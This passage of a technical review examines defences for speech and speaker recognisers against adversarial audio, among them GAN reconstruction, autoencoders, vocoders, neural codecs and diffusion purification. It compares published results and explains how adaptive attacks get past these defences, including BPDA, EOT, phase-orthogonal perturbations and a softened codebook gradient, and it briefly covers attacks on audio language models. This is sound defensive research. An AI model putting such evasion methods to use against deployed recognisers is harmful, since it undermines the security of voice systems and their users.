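One stated purpose of the new attack is to counter defences that measure the distance between clean and adversarial distributions. Against undefended DeepSpeech, it raised the WER to 88%, compared with 79% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its examples also survived four successive playbacks through the air, while Carlini and Wagner's survived none. Neither result shows that its examples would have a small γ. But if an attacker can choose how close an example lies to natural speech, a large distance is a property of particular attacks, not of adversarial examples in general. The cyclic paper cites this attack, but it is not among the six the paper tests.

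### What the input's own phase can carry

The class-conditional version reuses the recording's phases because estimated phases would add noise. The drawback is that the attacker's changes to those phases never pass through the generator.

The STFT is easier to analyse than a wavelet transform, and the same reasoning applies roughly to both. In one frame and at one frequency, the speech can be drawn as an arrow whose length is the magnitude and whose direction is the phase. The perturbation adds a much shorter arrow to its tip. The part of the perturbation parallel to the speech changes the magnitude, and the part at right angles changes the phase. A generator that restores the original magnitude perfectly therefore removes only the parallel part. If the perturbation points in a random direction, half of its energy remains on average, a reduction of only 3 dB, compared with 21 dB in the linear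 example for Defense-GAN, where the generator replaced the whole signal.

An attacker who knows about the defence could put nearly all of the perturbation at right angles to the speech. A perturbation 31 dB below the speech at some frequency would then change the phase there by at most 1.6 degrees and the magnitude hardly at all.

The phases in the cyclic version's spectrograms can affect DeepSpeech's features, even though DeepSpeech computes them from magnitudes, because the two divide the audio differently. DeepSpeech's frames are 20 milliseconds apart, while the cyclic version's spectrograms use 50-millisecond frames. A click has a flat magnitude spectrum whether it comes near the start or the end of a 50-millisecond frame, so only the phases in that frame show when it happened. After reconstruction, the click's timing determines which of DeepSpeech's frames contain it, and therefore which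 frames' magnitudes it affects. Neighbouring frames overlap, which limits how freely an attacker could use this.

The phases also give the attacker a simple gradient. Even if the search for z* is not differentiable, an attacker can treat the generated spectrogram as fixed for one step, differentiate through the phases alone, and then run the search again. The strength of such an attack is unknown. A simple control would combine the phases of a recording with an unrelated or flat spectrogram and transcribe the result. If the recogniser still returned some of the speaker's or the attacker's words, the phases would be carrying them past the generator.

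### Three later versions

*Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (2021) prevents the attacker's phases from reaching the recogniser directly. It uses an STFT spectrogram, discards the phases and estimates new ones with Griffin-Lim, the algorithm in WaveGuard's mel transformation. This introduces the usual reconstruction errors. The search still minimises the chordal adjustment, with an extra regularisation term.

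The rest of the redesign addresses mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN's generator learns to produce only a few kinds of output. This makes the results repetitive in most uses of a GAN, but it is more damaging in a latent search, because when the generator can't produce anything close to a recording, the search returns the nearest output it can find, which is wrong. The Sobolev version trains the generator against five discriminators and constrains it to stabilise training and increase the number of modes it learns.

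"Sobolev" refers to the integral probability metric used in training. The scoring function f is the discriminator, also called a critic. Without some limit on f, the critic could increase the difference in scores indefinitely just by scaling up every score, which would give the generator no useful training signal. The Wasserstein GAN that Samangouei and colleagues used limits how steeply f may change at any point, whereas a Sobolev GAN limits only the average squared steepness.

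The cyclic version returns to wavelets and uses two generators. A cyclic GAN normally learns to convert one kind of image into another and back, but here the second generator, a simpler network, only regularises the main one, and training penalises disagreement between them. The search first finds a latent vector for which the main generator's output is close to the recording's spectrogram, then refines the vector to make the two generators' outputs more alike. Esmaeilpour and colleagues do not explain why agreement should help at this second stage. Presumably an output that both networks can produce is more likely to be typical speech. But the second stage does not compare the output with the recording, so it could also move the result away from what the speaker said.

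The paper does not make clear whether the cyclic version reuses the attacker's phases. Its spectrogram contains no phase because it is the squared magnitude of the wavelet transform, and the paper says only that an inverse transform reconstructs the signal. One of the works it cites for this step is on Griffin-Lim.

*RSD-GAN* (Esmaeilpour, Chaalia and Cardinal, 2022) returns to the Sobolev design and adds a regulariser to the critic to control it better during training. The regulariser uses room impulse responses, which describe how a room changes a sound between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

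### Results on attacked recordings

The cyclic paper gives the most detailed comparison. Esmaeilpour and colleagues took 15,000 English clips from Common Voice and LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They trained the GANs on 70% of the clips and used the rest for the attacks, with five wrong target phrases chosen at random. The table gives the WER, then the share of sentences transcribed exactly, averaged over ten repetitions. Yakura's attack and Metamorph are designed to work over the air. The evolutionary attack is Khare and colleagues' black-box method.

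| Attack | Recogniser | Class-conditional | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | 16.75% / 60.17% | 8.19% / 71.19% |
| Yakura | DeepSpeech | 15.97% / 62.19% | 11.52% / 73.11% |
| Metamorph | DeepSpeech | 10.26% / 74.64% | 17.42% / 70.82% |
| Evolutionary | DeepSpeech | 12.32% / 62.71% | 7.36% / 71.11% |
| Imperio | Kaldi | 12.87% / 62.99% | 7.49% / 71.01% |
| Qin, robust | Lingvo | 11.51% / 62.58% | 9.45% / 70.96% |

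The cyclic version did better against every attack except Metamorph, and both versions beat an autoencoder-based defence in all six tests. However, the cyclic version often scored slightly worse than the others on two of three automatic measures of sound quality, which Esmaeilpour and colleagues attribute to overly smooth spectrograms.

They also argue that stable training leads to a better defence, and their figures fit this. Wherever the cyclic GAN learned more modes than the class-conditional one, its WER was lower, and against Metamorph, where it learned fewer, its WER was higher. The number of modes also differs from attack to attack, with the cyclic GAN averaging 4.52 against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 2.55 against Metamorph. This is odd, because a generator trained only on clean speech should not depend on an attack that comes later. Each row may come from separately trained GANs,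 in which case some of the difference between attacks may be due to luck in training.

#### The missing tests on clean speech

None of the three later papers reports how its defence affects unattacked recordings, so it is difficult to tell what causes the remaining errors. With the cyclic version, the share of sentences transcribed exactly stays between 70.8% and 73.1% across six quite different attacks on three recognisers. One explanation is that the generator damages a similar share of sentences whether or not they have been attacked. If about 71% of clean recordings were also transcribed exactly, the defence would be removing the perturbations almost completely but spoiling many ordinary commands. A figure of 95% would instead mean that the attacks caused most of the errors.

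The results also depend on the recognisers' own accuracy. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of clean sentences exactly in Qin and colleagues' test, but 71% in the cyclic test after an attack and a reconstruction. The clips in the cyclic test may have been shorter or easier. The recognisers had also been trained on Common Voice and LibriSpeech, the source of the test clips, so their training data may have included some of those clips.

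The cyclic paper also does not report how often the attacker's phrase survived, but WER gives a rough indication. Against both Metamorph and the evolutionary attack, the cyclic version got about 29% of sentences wrong. If the wrong sentences were of average length, about 60% of their words were wrong under Metamorph and about 25% under the evolutionary attack. A sentence with 25% of its words wrong is probably a damaged version of what the speaker said, but one with 60% wrong could contain much of the attacker's command.

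#### How strong were the attacks?

The attack paper, by the same three researchers, gives results for five of these attacks without a defence, on 1,000 clips from the same two collections. The WER was between 68% and 80%, so the drop to between 7% and 17% with the cyclic version is large. But the undefended recognisers transcribed 31% to 47% of the sentences exactly. The figure was 31% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on every clip in the original work. The attack seems to have been weaker in the later test, perhaps because of a tighter limit on loudness or a shorter search.

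If the attack in the cyclic test was equally weak, many of the 71% of sentences transcribed exactly needed no defence. If 31% of all sentences would have survived the attack anyway, and the defence did not harm them, then the defence restored another 40% of all sentences, or about 58% of those the attack had changed.

### One defence, three different scores

Three papers tested the class-conditional version against nominally the same attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Its WER was 5.37% in its own paper, 14.52% in the Sobolev paper and 16.75% in the cyclic paper. The new constrained model in the Sobolev paper scored 4.21%. Compared with the 14.52% in the same paper, this suggests that the new design removed more than two-thirds of the errors, but compared with the original 5.37%, the improvement is about one percentage point.

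The two papers' tests differed. The original paper covers DeepSpeech and Lingvo, and the Sobolev paper adds Kaldi and a wider set of attacks. Another baseline, a defence based on compression, also did worse in the second paper: its WER against the genetic attack was 27.41%, up from 3.81% in the first. Compression has no GAN that can collapse in training, so the most likely cause is a difference in the test itself. The clips, attack strength, DeepSpeech version and compression settings could all have contributed. The baseline's worse result also makes it less likely that Esmaeilpour and colleagues merely retrained their old GAN badly.

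Comparisons within a paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers, but they can still mislead. Changing the test moved the class-conditional score by 9 to 11 percentage points, about as much as the advantage claimed for the Sobolev version. An unusually favourable set of clips or a poorly trained baseline could explain a gap of that size.

*RSD-GAN* does little to settle this, because it averages its results over all the attacks. On Kaldi and Lingvo, the earlier Sobolev version still had the lower WER. Averages also hide weaknesses that an attacker would exploit if free to choose the attack. Over the four attacks on DeepSpeech in the table, the cyclic version has a lower mean WER (11.1%) than the class-conditional one (13.8%), even though it is much worse against Metamorph.

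The same laboratory developed all four defences and ran the baselines, so a replication by another group would help, but none has come to light. Few other researchers have taken up the class-conditional paper or *RSD-GAN*, which have 13 and three Scopus citations respectively, according to the university's publication records. Replicating the cyclic version should at least be possible, since Esmaeilpour and colleagues say its source code is available online.

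### Attackers who know about the defence

The cyclic paper describes most of its attacks as white-box, but they are computed without taking the GAN into account, so they are zero-knowledge attacks on the defence. Several are designed to survive echoes and background noise, but that design did little to help Qin and colleagues' robust attack against most of WaveGuard's transformations.

The first of the four papers includes a short adaptive test using BPDA. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report that under this attack the defence needed 2.37 and 3.12 times more search steps, in the two cases they give, to reach similar scores. The Sobolev, cyclic and RSD-GAN papers report no adaptive attack.

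The extra steps suggest that the attack had some effect on the original search, but they also change the system under test. A perturbation computed against a short search is no longer fully adaptive once the defender lengthens the search, so the attacker should be allowed to optimise again against the longer one. Otherwise the defender adapts last, whereas in practice attackers can study a finished product for as long as they like.

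BPDA may also be a poor choice of attack here, because a generator with 128 latent variables probably changes a speech spectrogram considerably. Its output may not line up with the input well enough for an approximate gradient to be useful, as happened with WaveGuard's LPC transformation. Jalal and colleagues' attack, which searches the generator's range, would be a better test. It defeated the original Defense-GAN after BPDA had only partly succeeded, but nobody appears to have tried it on the speech versions.

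Results for a simpler defence are another reason to test the GAN defences against adaptive white-box attacks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition System*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) placed a denoiser trained on stored adversarial examples in front of a more recent recogniser. It failed against adaptive white-box attacks, but fine-tuning it on attacks against the denoiser and recogniser together made it more robust. A denoiser is much easier to differentiate through than the GANs' latent search, so its failure doesn't show that the GANs would fail.

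### Long clips, noise and several speakers

The Sobolev paper reports that its defence has difficulty with clips longer than six seconds, with noisy recordings and with several speakers. *RSD-GAN* also performed worse on long recordings with more than one speaker.

The fixed size of the spectrogram probably explains part of the problem with length. The cyclic version uses 50-millisecond frames that overlap by half, which gives 40 frames a second, so a 3.2-second clip exactly fills the spectrogram's 128 columns. A six-second clip has 240 frames, so rescaling squeezes almost two into each column. Each column then covers 47 milliseconds of new sound, whereas DeepSpeech makes a prediction every 20 milliseconds. A short consonant can disappear at this resolution before the search begins.

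The latent vector is an even tighter limit. In the class-conditional version, its 128 numbers have to specify the words, voice and timing of the whole clip. That is about 21 numbers per second for a six-second recording, compared with about 1,600 for WaveGuard's LPC transformation. If the clip also contains a second speaker or a passing car, the same 128 numbers have to describe those sounds too. The defender can't simply lengthen the vector, because a generator with a larger range can also reproduce more of the attacker's perturbation.

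These limits would affect meetings, phone calls and dictation much more than a voice assistant that hears one person give a brief command in a quiet room. Cutting a long recording into pieces of a few seconds is an obvious workaround, but each piece would need its own search, and a cut in the middle of a word could cause new errors. It also would not help with noise or overlapping voices, which can occur in even very short clips.

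## Reconstruction in one pass: autoencoders, vocoders and neural codecs

The latent searches in Defense-GAN and its speech variants are slow. A search with 200 steps and 10 restarts runs the generator forwards and backwards 2,000 times for one input. An autoencoder avoids the search by training a second network, the encoder, to compute the latent vector directly from the input. A decoder then turns the vector into the replacement, so reconstruction takes a single pass. Vocoders and neural codecs also rebuild a recording in one pass. These defences differ mainly in their bottleneck, the reduced description from which they rebuild the sound. The bottleneck determines which parts of a perturbation can get through.

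### What gets through the bottleneck

Training an autoencoder minimises the difference between its input and its output. If the latent vector is short, the network has to discard whatever contributes least to the average error. A perturbation 31 dB below the speech has about 0.08% of the speech's energy, so omitting it barely increases the error. Omitting a faint consonant also adds little error, but a speech recogniser may need that consonant. Hussain and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues tried an autoencoder on adversarial recordings and found that it did not recover the correct transcripts.

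A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits the information in the latent vector by adding noise to it. For an input x, the encoder gives a probability distribution q(z|x) instead of a single vector, and the decoder works from a random sample z. Training maximises

E[log P(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ P(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for departing from a fixed distribution P(z), usually a standard Gaussian. For one latent number with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A number with mean 0 and variance 1 has zero penalty, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the input. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. The network therefore encodes a detail only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty, which a faint perturbation may not do.

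In a comparison of preprocessing defences for speaker recognition, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) built a VAE that relies heavily on this penalty. Its latent representation has the equivalent of 100 values per frame, more than the 80 in the input spectrogram, so size alone does not force it to discard information. They also trained it to produce clean spectrograms from noisy ones.

A neural vocoder has a fixed bottleneck, usually a mel spectrogram. Like WaveGuard's mel transformation, this bottleneck discards the phases and the fine detail within each frequency band. The vocoder fills these in with a network trained on speech, whereas WaveGuard uses the Griffin-Lim algorithm. Joshi and colleagues used Parallel WaveGAN, whose generator takes the mel spectrogram and a random signal as long as the recording, and outputs the whole waveform at once.

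Any part of the perturbation that shows up in the mel spectrogram goes into the vocoder. Joshi and colleagues' speaker recogniser also computes its features from a mel spectrogram, so a vocoder that reproduced its input spectrogram perfectly would give the recogniser almost the same features as before, including the attacker's changes. The vocoder can protect this recogniser only through its reconstruction errors, such as a tendency to generate ordinary speech from a slightly unusual spectrogram.

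#### Codebooks

A neural codec compresses audio for transmission. Its encoder turns each short frame into a vector, and the codec replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. It transmits only the entry's number, because the receiver has the same codebook. In residual vector quantisation (RVQ), a second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error left by the second, and so on.

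The effect on a perturbation is easiest to see with single numbers instead of vectors. Suppose the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The codec approximates 7.3 as 5 + 2 = 7 and discards the remaining 0.3. If a perturbation raises the input to 7.4, the output is still 7, so the perturbation is removed. If it raises the input to 7.6, the nearest first entry is 10, the remainder is −2.4, and the output is 10 − 2 = 8, so a change of 0.3 in the input becomes a change of 1 in the output. Codebook lookup therefore removes many small perturbations but enlarges those that cross a boundary between entries.

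Using more codebooks makes the copy more accurate but raises the bit rate. Meta's EnCodec codec uses 1.5 kilobits per second (kbps) with two codebooks and 4.5 kbps with six. Uncompressed 16-bit speech at 16,000 samples per second takes 256 kbps.

### A GAN trained to remove known noise

An early defence of this type protects a speech emotion classifier. Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a GAN whose generator is an autoencoder. The generator takes the acoustic features of a noisy recording, instead of a random latent vector, and outputs a cleaned version. The discriminator learns to distinguish cleaned features from real ones. A separate network then classifies the emotion as positive or negative.

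The attack added café, meeting or station noise, scaled to resemble the background noise already in the recording. Five listeners could not distinguish 96% of the altered clips from the originals in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues, or 91% in FAU-AIBO, recordings of children talking to a robot dog. On FAU-AIBO, the GAN reduced the classifier's error from 63–69%, depending on the noise, to 35–38%, compared with 31.7% on the original recordings. On IEMOCAP, it reduced the error from 66–70% to 46–49%, compared with 43.6% on the originals. The GAN therefore removed most of the error that the attack had added. But guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so the defended classifier did little better than chance on IEMOCAP.

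The undefended error rates are hard to interpret. Noise that only hid the emotion should push the error towards 50%, not 70%. The paper also reports the undefended error for café noise on FAU-AIBO as 68.8% in one table and 56.9% in another.

More importantly, nobody optimised this noise against the classifier, and Latif and colleagues trained the GAN on the same three kinds of noise. They acknowledge that the GAN requires the type of adversarial example to be known in advance. Their results show that a GAN can remove the kinds of background noise it was trained on, but give little evidence about whether it can resist an attacker who computes a perturbation.

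### Four defences under approximate and exact gradients

A weakness of one-pass defences is that an attacker who has the weights of the autoencoder or vocoder can differentiate through it as easily as through the recogniser. The attacker backpropagates through one extra network instead of hundreds of search steps, so the attack, like the defence, is fast.

Joshi and colleagues tested Defense-GAN, the VAE, the vocoder and added Gaussian noise on a system that had to identify which of 40 speakers was talking in each of 1,283 LibriSpeech recordings. All the attacks were untargeted, which they expected to be harder to resist. For the VAE and the vocoder, they compared two kinds of adaptive attack. One approximates the defence's gradient with BPDA, as an attacker without the defence's weights might, and the other computes the exact gradient through the defence and the recogniser together.

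The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small FGSM steps up to a maximum norm. Joshi and colleagues scaled the audio to between −1 and 1, so norms of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 are about 33, 330 and 3,300 in 16-bit units. They also used Carlini and Wagner's image attack, which minimises the L2 norm. The table gives the percentage of recordings whose speaker the system identified correctly.

| Defence | Gradient | No attack | BIM 0.001 | BIM 0.01 | BIM 0.1 | Carlini and Wagner |
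|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA | 95.9 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 60.9 |
| VAE | BPDA | 98.9 | 67.2 | 12.7 | 0.9 | 56.1 |
| VAE | Exact | 99.4 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 50.2 |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| Noise | Exact | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 |
| Noise, then vocoder | BPDA | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
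| Noise, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 92.8 |

Defense-GAN did badly even though its search kept attackers from computing exact gradients. The spectrograms it generated were so smooth that speakers became harder to recognise even in clean recordings. Joshi and colleagues therefore averaged each generated spectrogram with the original, which left half of the attacker's change to the spectrogram in place. Raising the generated spectrogram's weight to 75% reduced accuracy on clean recordings to 72%.

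The VAE also lowered accuracy on clean recordings to about 91% at first, and Joshi and colleagues had to fine-tune the recogniser on the VAE's output to reach the figures in the table. The vocoder needed no such fine-tuning, but its effectiveness depended on its training data. With a public version trained on Arctic, a small set of studio recordings, accuracy under BIM at 0.1 with BPDA was 64.4%, compared with 97.2% for the version trained on VoxCeleb2, which covers thousands of speakers.

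The vocoder's results depend almost entirely on how the attacker computes the gradient. Under BIM at 0.01, accuracy was 99.5% with BPDA and 0.8% with exact gradients. BPDA probably failed for the same reason as with WaveGuard's LPC transformation, since the vocoder also generates a new waveform whose samples do not line up with the input. The VAE rebuilds a spectrogram that still corresponds to the original cell by cell, so BPDA approximates its gradient better, and switching to exact gradients made less difference.

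Joshi and colleagues recommend adding noise and then applying the vocoder, which gave an average accuracy of 93% over twelve attacks using BPDA. When the same attacks used exact gradients, the average was about 76%, the same as for noise without a vocoder. The vocoder therefore added no measurable protection on average against an attacker who had its weights, and noise alone did better under BIM at 0.01.

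The figures for noise may be too high. Joshi and colleagues do not mention using EOT to average over the random noise, and their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack took at most ten gradient steps for each value of the constant c.

They also tested the vocoder on speaker verification with exact gradients. They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Without an attack, the vocoder raised the EER from 2.2% to 3.1%. Under BIM at 0.0001, only about 3 in 16-bit units, it reduced the EER from 48.9% to 24.0%. At 0.001, the EER was 50% with or without the vocoder. Adding noise before the vocoder lowered this to 27.9%, but raised the EER without an attack to 21.3%, which would make the system unusable for most purposes.

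### Comparing verification scores

A speaker verification system can compare its scores before and after reconstruction, as WaveGuard does with transcripts. The detector raises an alarm when |s − s′| exceeds a threshold, where s is the score for the original recording and s′ the score for the rebuilt one. Haibin Wu and colleagues did this with a vocoder. In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) replaced the vocoder with a codec and compared 15 codec variants. They set the threshold on genuine recordings to give a chosen false-alarm rate, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

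The table gives the percentage of BIM examples that some of these detectors caught, with a maximum norm of 10.

| Reconstruction | Bit rate | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 48.5 | 14.9 |
| AcademiCodec, 16 kHz | 2 kbps | 83.2 | 52.4 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 kbps | 92.8 | 76.0 |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 6 kbps | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| AudioDec | 6.4 kbps | 82.4 | 53.3 |
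| FunCodec, best variant | 16 kbps | 98.1 | 92.4 |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 24 kbps | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | – | 97.3 | 88.6 |

Bit rate explains only part of the variation. At 1.5 kbps, EnCodec distorts genuine speech so much that the score changes for genuine and adversarial recordings overlap. But DAC did far better than AudioDec at almost the same bit rate, and quadrupling DAC's bit rate made little difference. Quieter perturbations were harder to detect. With a maximum norm of 5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, DAC caught 83.3% and the vocoder 68.6%.

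As with WaveGuard, good detection did not require good recovery. Under an attack with a maximum norm of 10, reconstruction lowered the EER from 90.6% to 29.3% with DAC and 52.2% with the vocoder. An EER above 50% means that impostors tend to score higher than genuine speakers. Without an attack, reconstruction raised the EER only from 2.9% to between 3.3% and 3.5%, so DAC's EER was about nine times as high under attack as without one.

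Later tests on another verification system also support detection with codecs. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that SpeechTokenizer detected 95.95% of adversarial examples from a 50-step gradient attack, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Neither group tested its codec detector against an attacker who took the codec into account. Such an attacker would look for a perturbation that produces the same score with and without reconstruction. This may be easier than evading WaveGuard, because a verification score is a single number, whereas a targeted attack on WaveGuard has to make two transcripts match.

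### Codecs as purifiers

Bai and colleagues also used three codecs to purify recordings for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification network. The white-box attack in the table takes 50 gradient steps with a limit on the L2 norm. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack that repeatedly queries the system to get an impostor accepted.

| Codec | EER, no attack | EER, white-box attack | FAKEBOB success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
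| None | 1.25% | 75.75% | 76.60% |
| DAC | 1.70% | 16.45% | 3.33% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 8.65% | 5.67% |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.25% | 2.40% |

DAC did the least harm to genuine recordings but gave the least protection against the white-box attack, while the reverse was true of AcademiCodec. Lengthening Defense-GAN's latent vector involves the same trade-off. Verification with a codec took less than 2% of the recording's duration on a data-centre graphics card. Neither attack was designed to account for the codecs, and Bai and colleagues left codecs out of their adaptive test.

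*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) placed EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of the speech recognisers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. At about 4.5 kbps, these neural codecs did much better than conventional compression against an attacker unaware of them. With wav2vec 2.0 and a perturbation peaking 60 dB below the speech, the word error rate was 10.1% without a defence. The neural codecs reduced it to between 5.2% and 6.3%, but MP3 and Opus damaged the speech so much that it rose to about 17%.

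The next table compares this attack on Whisper with an adaptive attack that uses BPDA and EOT and allows a perturbation five times as large. Without a codec, both attacks are ordinary PGD. The WER on clean, unprocessed recordings was 5.25%.

| Processing | Attack ignores processing, −60 dB | Attack uses BPDA and EOT, −46 dB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 21.9% |
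| EnCodec, 4.5 kbps | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 4.5 kbps | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbps | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The neural codecs seem to do better when the attacker knows more and may use a louder perturbation. The adaptive test used only half of the clips, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Athalye and colleagues found the same warning sign in the original tests of Defense-GAN, where the attack was not finding a useful gradient.

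### Getting a gradient through a codebook

The exact gradient doesn't help the attacker here. In the example with single numbers, raising the input from 7.3 to 7.4 leaves the output at 7, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that the output will jump to 8 once the input passes 7.5. BPDA with the identity function instead assumes that the output rises by as much as the input, which is wrong on both sides of 7.5.

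Prescott and colleagues got around this by replacing the hard choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them. For a vector r and codebook entries e₁ to e_M, the weight of entry j is

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖r − eₖ‖² / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest entry dominates. For an input of 7.3 and τ = 1, the entry 5 gets a weight of 88% and the entry 10 gets 12%, giving a weighted average of 5.6. Raising the input slightly shifts some weight from 5 to 10, so the attacker can now tell which direction leads to the boundary. At τ = 0.1, almost all the weight is on 5, as in the real codec. The attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 over 100 steps, and Prescott and colleagues then test the resulting recording on the unmodified codec.

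This attack caused much more damage than BPDA, particularly when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. Against attackers who ignored the codec, a moderate number often gave the lowest WER, because too few codebooks damaged the speech and too many reproduced the perturbation. Against the new attack, this advantage largely disappeared, and adding codebooks often lowered the WER or made little difference. A defender who tested only against attackers who ignored the codec could therefore have chosen one of the weaker settings.

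Stronger attacks probably exist, since Prescott and colleagues used the same temperature schedule for every codec instead of tuning it. They tested only untargeted attacks, but codecs do not reliably stop targeted ones either. An earlier targeted attack on audio language models, which take speech as input and reply in text, failed almost completely when the recording passed through EnCodec. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) instead computed the perturbation in EnCodec's latent space, and concluded that lossy compression is not a reliable defence for these models.

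## Diffusion purification: adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to the recording to cover the perturbation, then removes the noise with a network trained on natural audio. The network can't easily distinguish the perturbation from the added noise, so ideally it removes both. Unlike codecs and autoencoders, the purifier doesn't rely on a bottleneck to block the perturbation.

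### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. Its forward process involves no learning. It takes a clean recording x₀ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of N steps:

xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · z

Here z is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every sample, and βₙ is a small number fixed in advance for each step. The factor √(1 − βₙ) shrinks the recording slightly to make room for the noise. Sums of Gaussian noise are also Gaussian, so the steps combine into a single one. With ᾱₙ for the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₙ),

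xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

As n grows, ᾱₙ falls towards zero and the speech disappears into the noise.

The reverse process uses a neural network, ε. During training, the network receives a noisy recording and its step number n, and estimates the noise z that the forward process added. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate. The trained model can then go back one step:

xₙ₋₁ = (xₙ − βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε(xₙ, n)) / √(1 − βₙ) + σₙ · z

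A reverse step subtracts part of the estimated noise, undoes the shrinking and adds fresh noise of size σₙ. To generate new speech, the model starts from pure noise and takes all N reverse steps. A purifier instead adds noise to the received recording up to an intermediate step n*, takes n* reverse steps, and passes the result to the recogniser.

DiffPure (2022) purified images by adding noise and then removing it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, applied the idea to audio with a purifier called AudioPure.

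The method works only because the network's estimate is imperfect. If the network estimated z exactly, subtracting it would restore the received recording, including the perturbation. But the network receives only the noisy recording, so its best estimate corresponds to an average over the clean recordings that could have produced that input. It learned about clean recordings from training data without adversarial perturbations.

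### How much noise covers a perturbation?

AudioPure uses DiffWave, a diffusion model that works directly on waveforms. DiffWave has 200 steps, and β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so βₙ is n/10,000. After one step, ᾱ is 0.9999 and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0001, or 0.01, on a scale where samples lie between −1 and 1. After three steps, ᾱ is 0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9997, or about 0.9994, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0245. In 16-bit units, the two standard deviations are about 330 and 800.

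The table compares the noise with a perturbation that shifts every sample by 0.002, the limit in most of Wu and colleagues' tests. It assumes that speech has an average amplitude of 0.1 and that a faint consonant is 20 dB quieter.

| Steps | Noise | Compared with perturbation | Compared with speech | Compared with faint consonant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 14 dB louder | 20 dB quieter | equal |
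| 3 | 0.024 | 22 dB louder | 12 dB quieter | 8 dB louder |
| 5 | 0.039 | 26 dB louder | 8 dB quieter | 12 dB louder |
| 10 | 0.074 | 31 dB louder | 3 dB quieter | 17 dB louder |

The noise may not cover a louder perturbation if there are too few noising steps, but too many will cover the consonants and eventually whole words, which the network then has to infer.

However, the noise's loudness overstates its effectiveness. A simple recogniser might add up the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip, each with a fixed plus or minus sign, and decide according to the total. An attacker who shifts every sample by 0.002 in the right direction changes the total by 32. Noise of 0.01 is five times as large per sample, but its positive and negative values mostly cancel, so it typically changes the total by only 0.01 × √16,000, or about 1.3. The perturbation still has about 25 times the effect of the noise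 after one step, and about 10 times after three.

Real recognisers are far from linear, and a perturbation computed without noise depends on fine details that noise disrupts. An attacker who accounts for the noise can choose a perturbation that doesn't depend on those details. Carlini and Wagner did this with a perturbation about 10 dB louder.

### Do clean and adversarial recordings become alike?

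Wu and colleagues support AudioPure with a theorem adapted from DiffPure. Let p be the distribution of clean recordings and q the distribution of adversarial ones, and let pₜ and qₜ be the same distributions after the forward process has run for time t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q) measures how different two distributions are. It is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is zero only if they are identical. The theorem states that

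dD(pₜ‖qₜ)/dt = −½ · β(t) · F(pₜ‖qₜ)

where F, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared difference between the gradients of log pₜ and log qₜ. F cannot be negative, so adding noise always brings the two distributions closer together until they are the same.

The theorem doesn't show how close the two distributions are after three steps. For one clip and its adversarial version, the divergence after n steps is ᾱₙ‖δ‖₂² / (2(1 − ᾱₙ)). If the perturbation shifts all 16,000 samples by 0.002, this is 320 after one step, 53 after three and 5.8 after ten. After three steps, an observer who knew both recordings could still tell almost without error which one a noisy version came from.

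The result also holds for any two distributions, including recordings of "five" and recordings of "nine". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that too much noise removes the meaning along with the perturbation.

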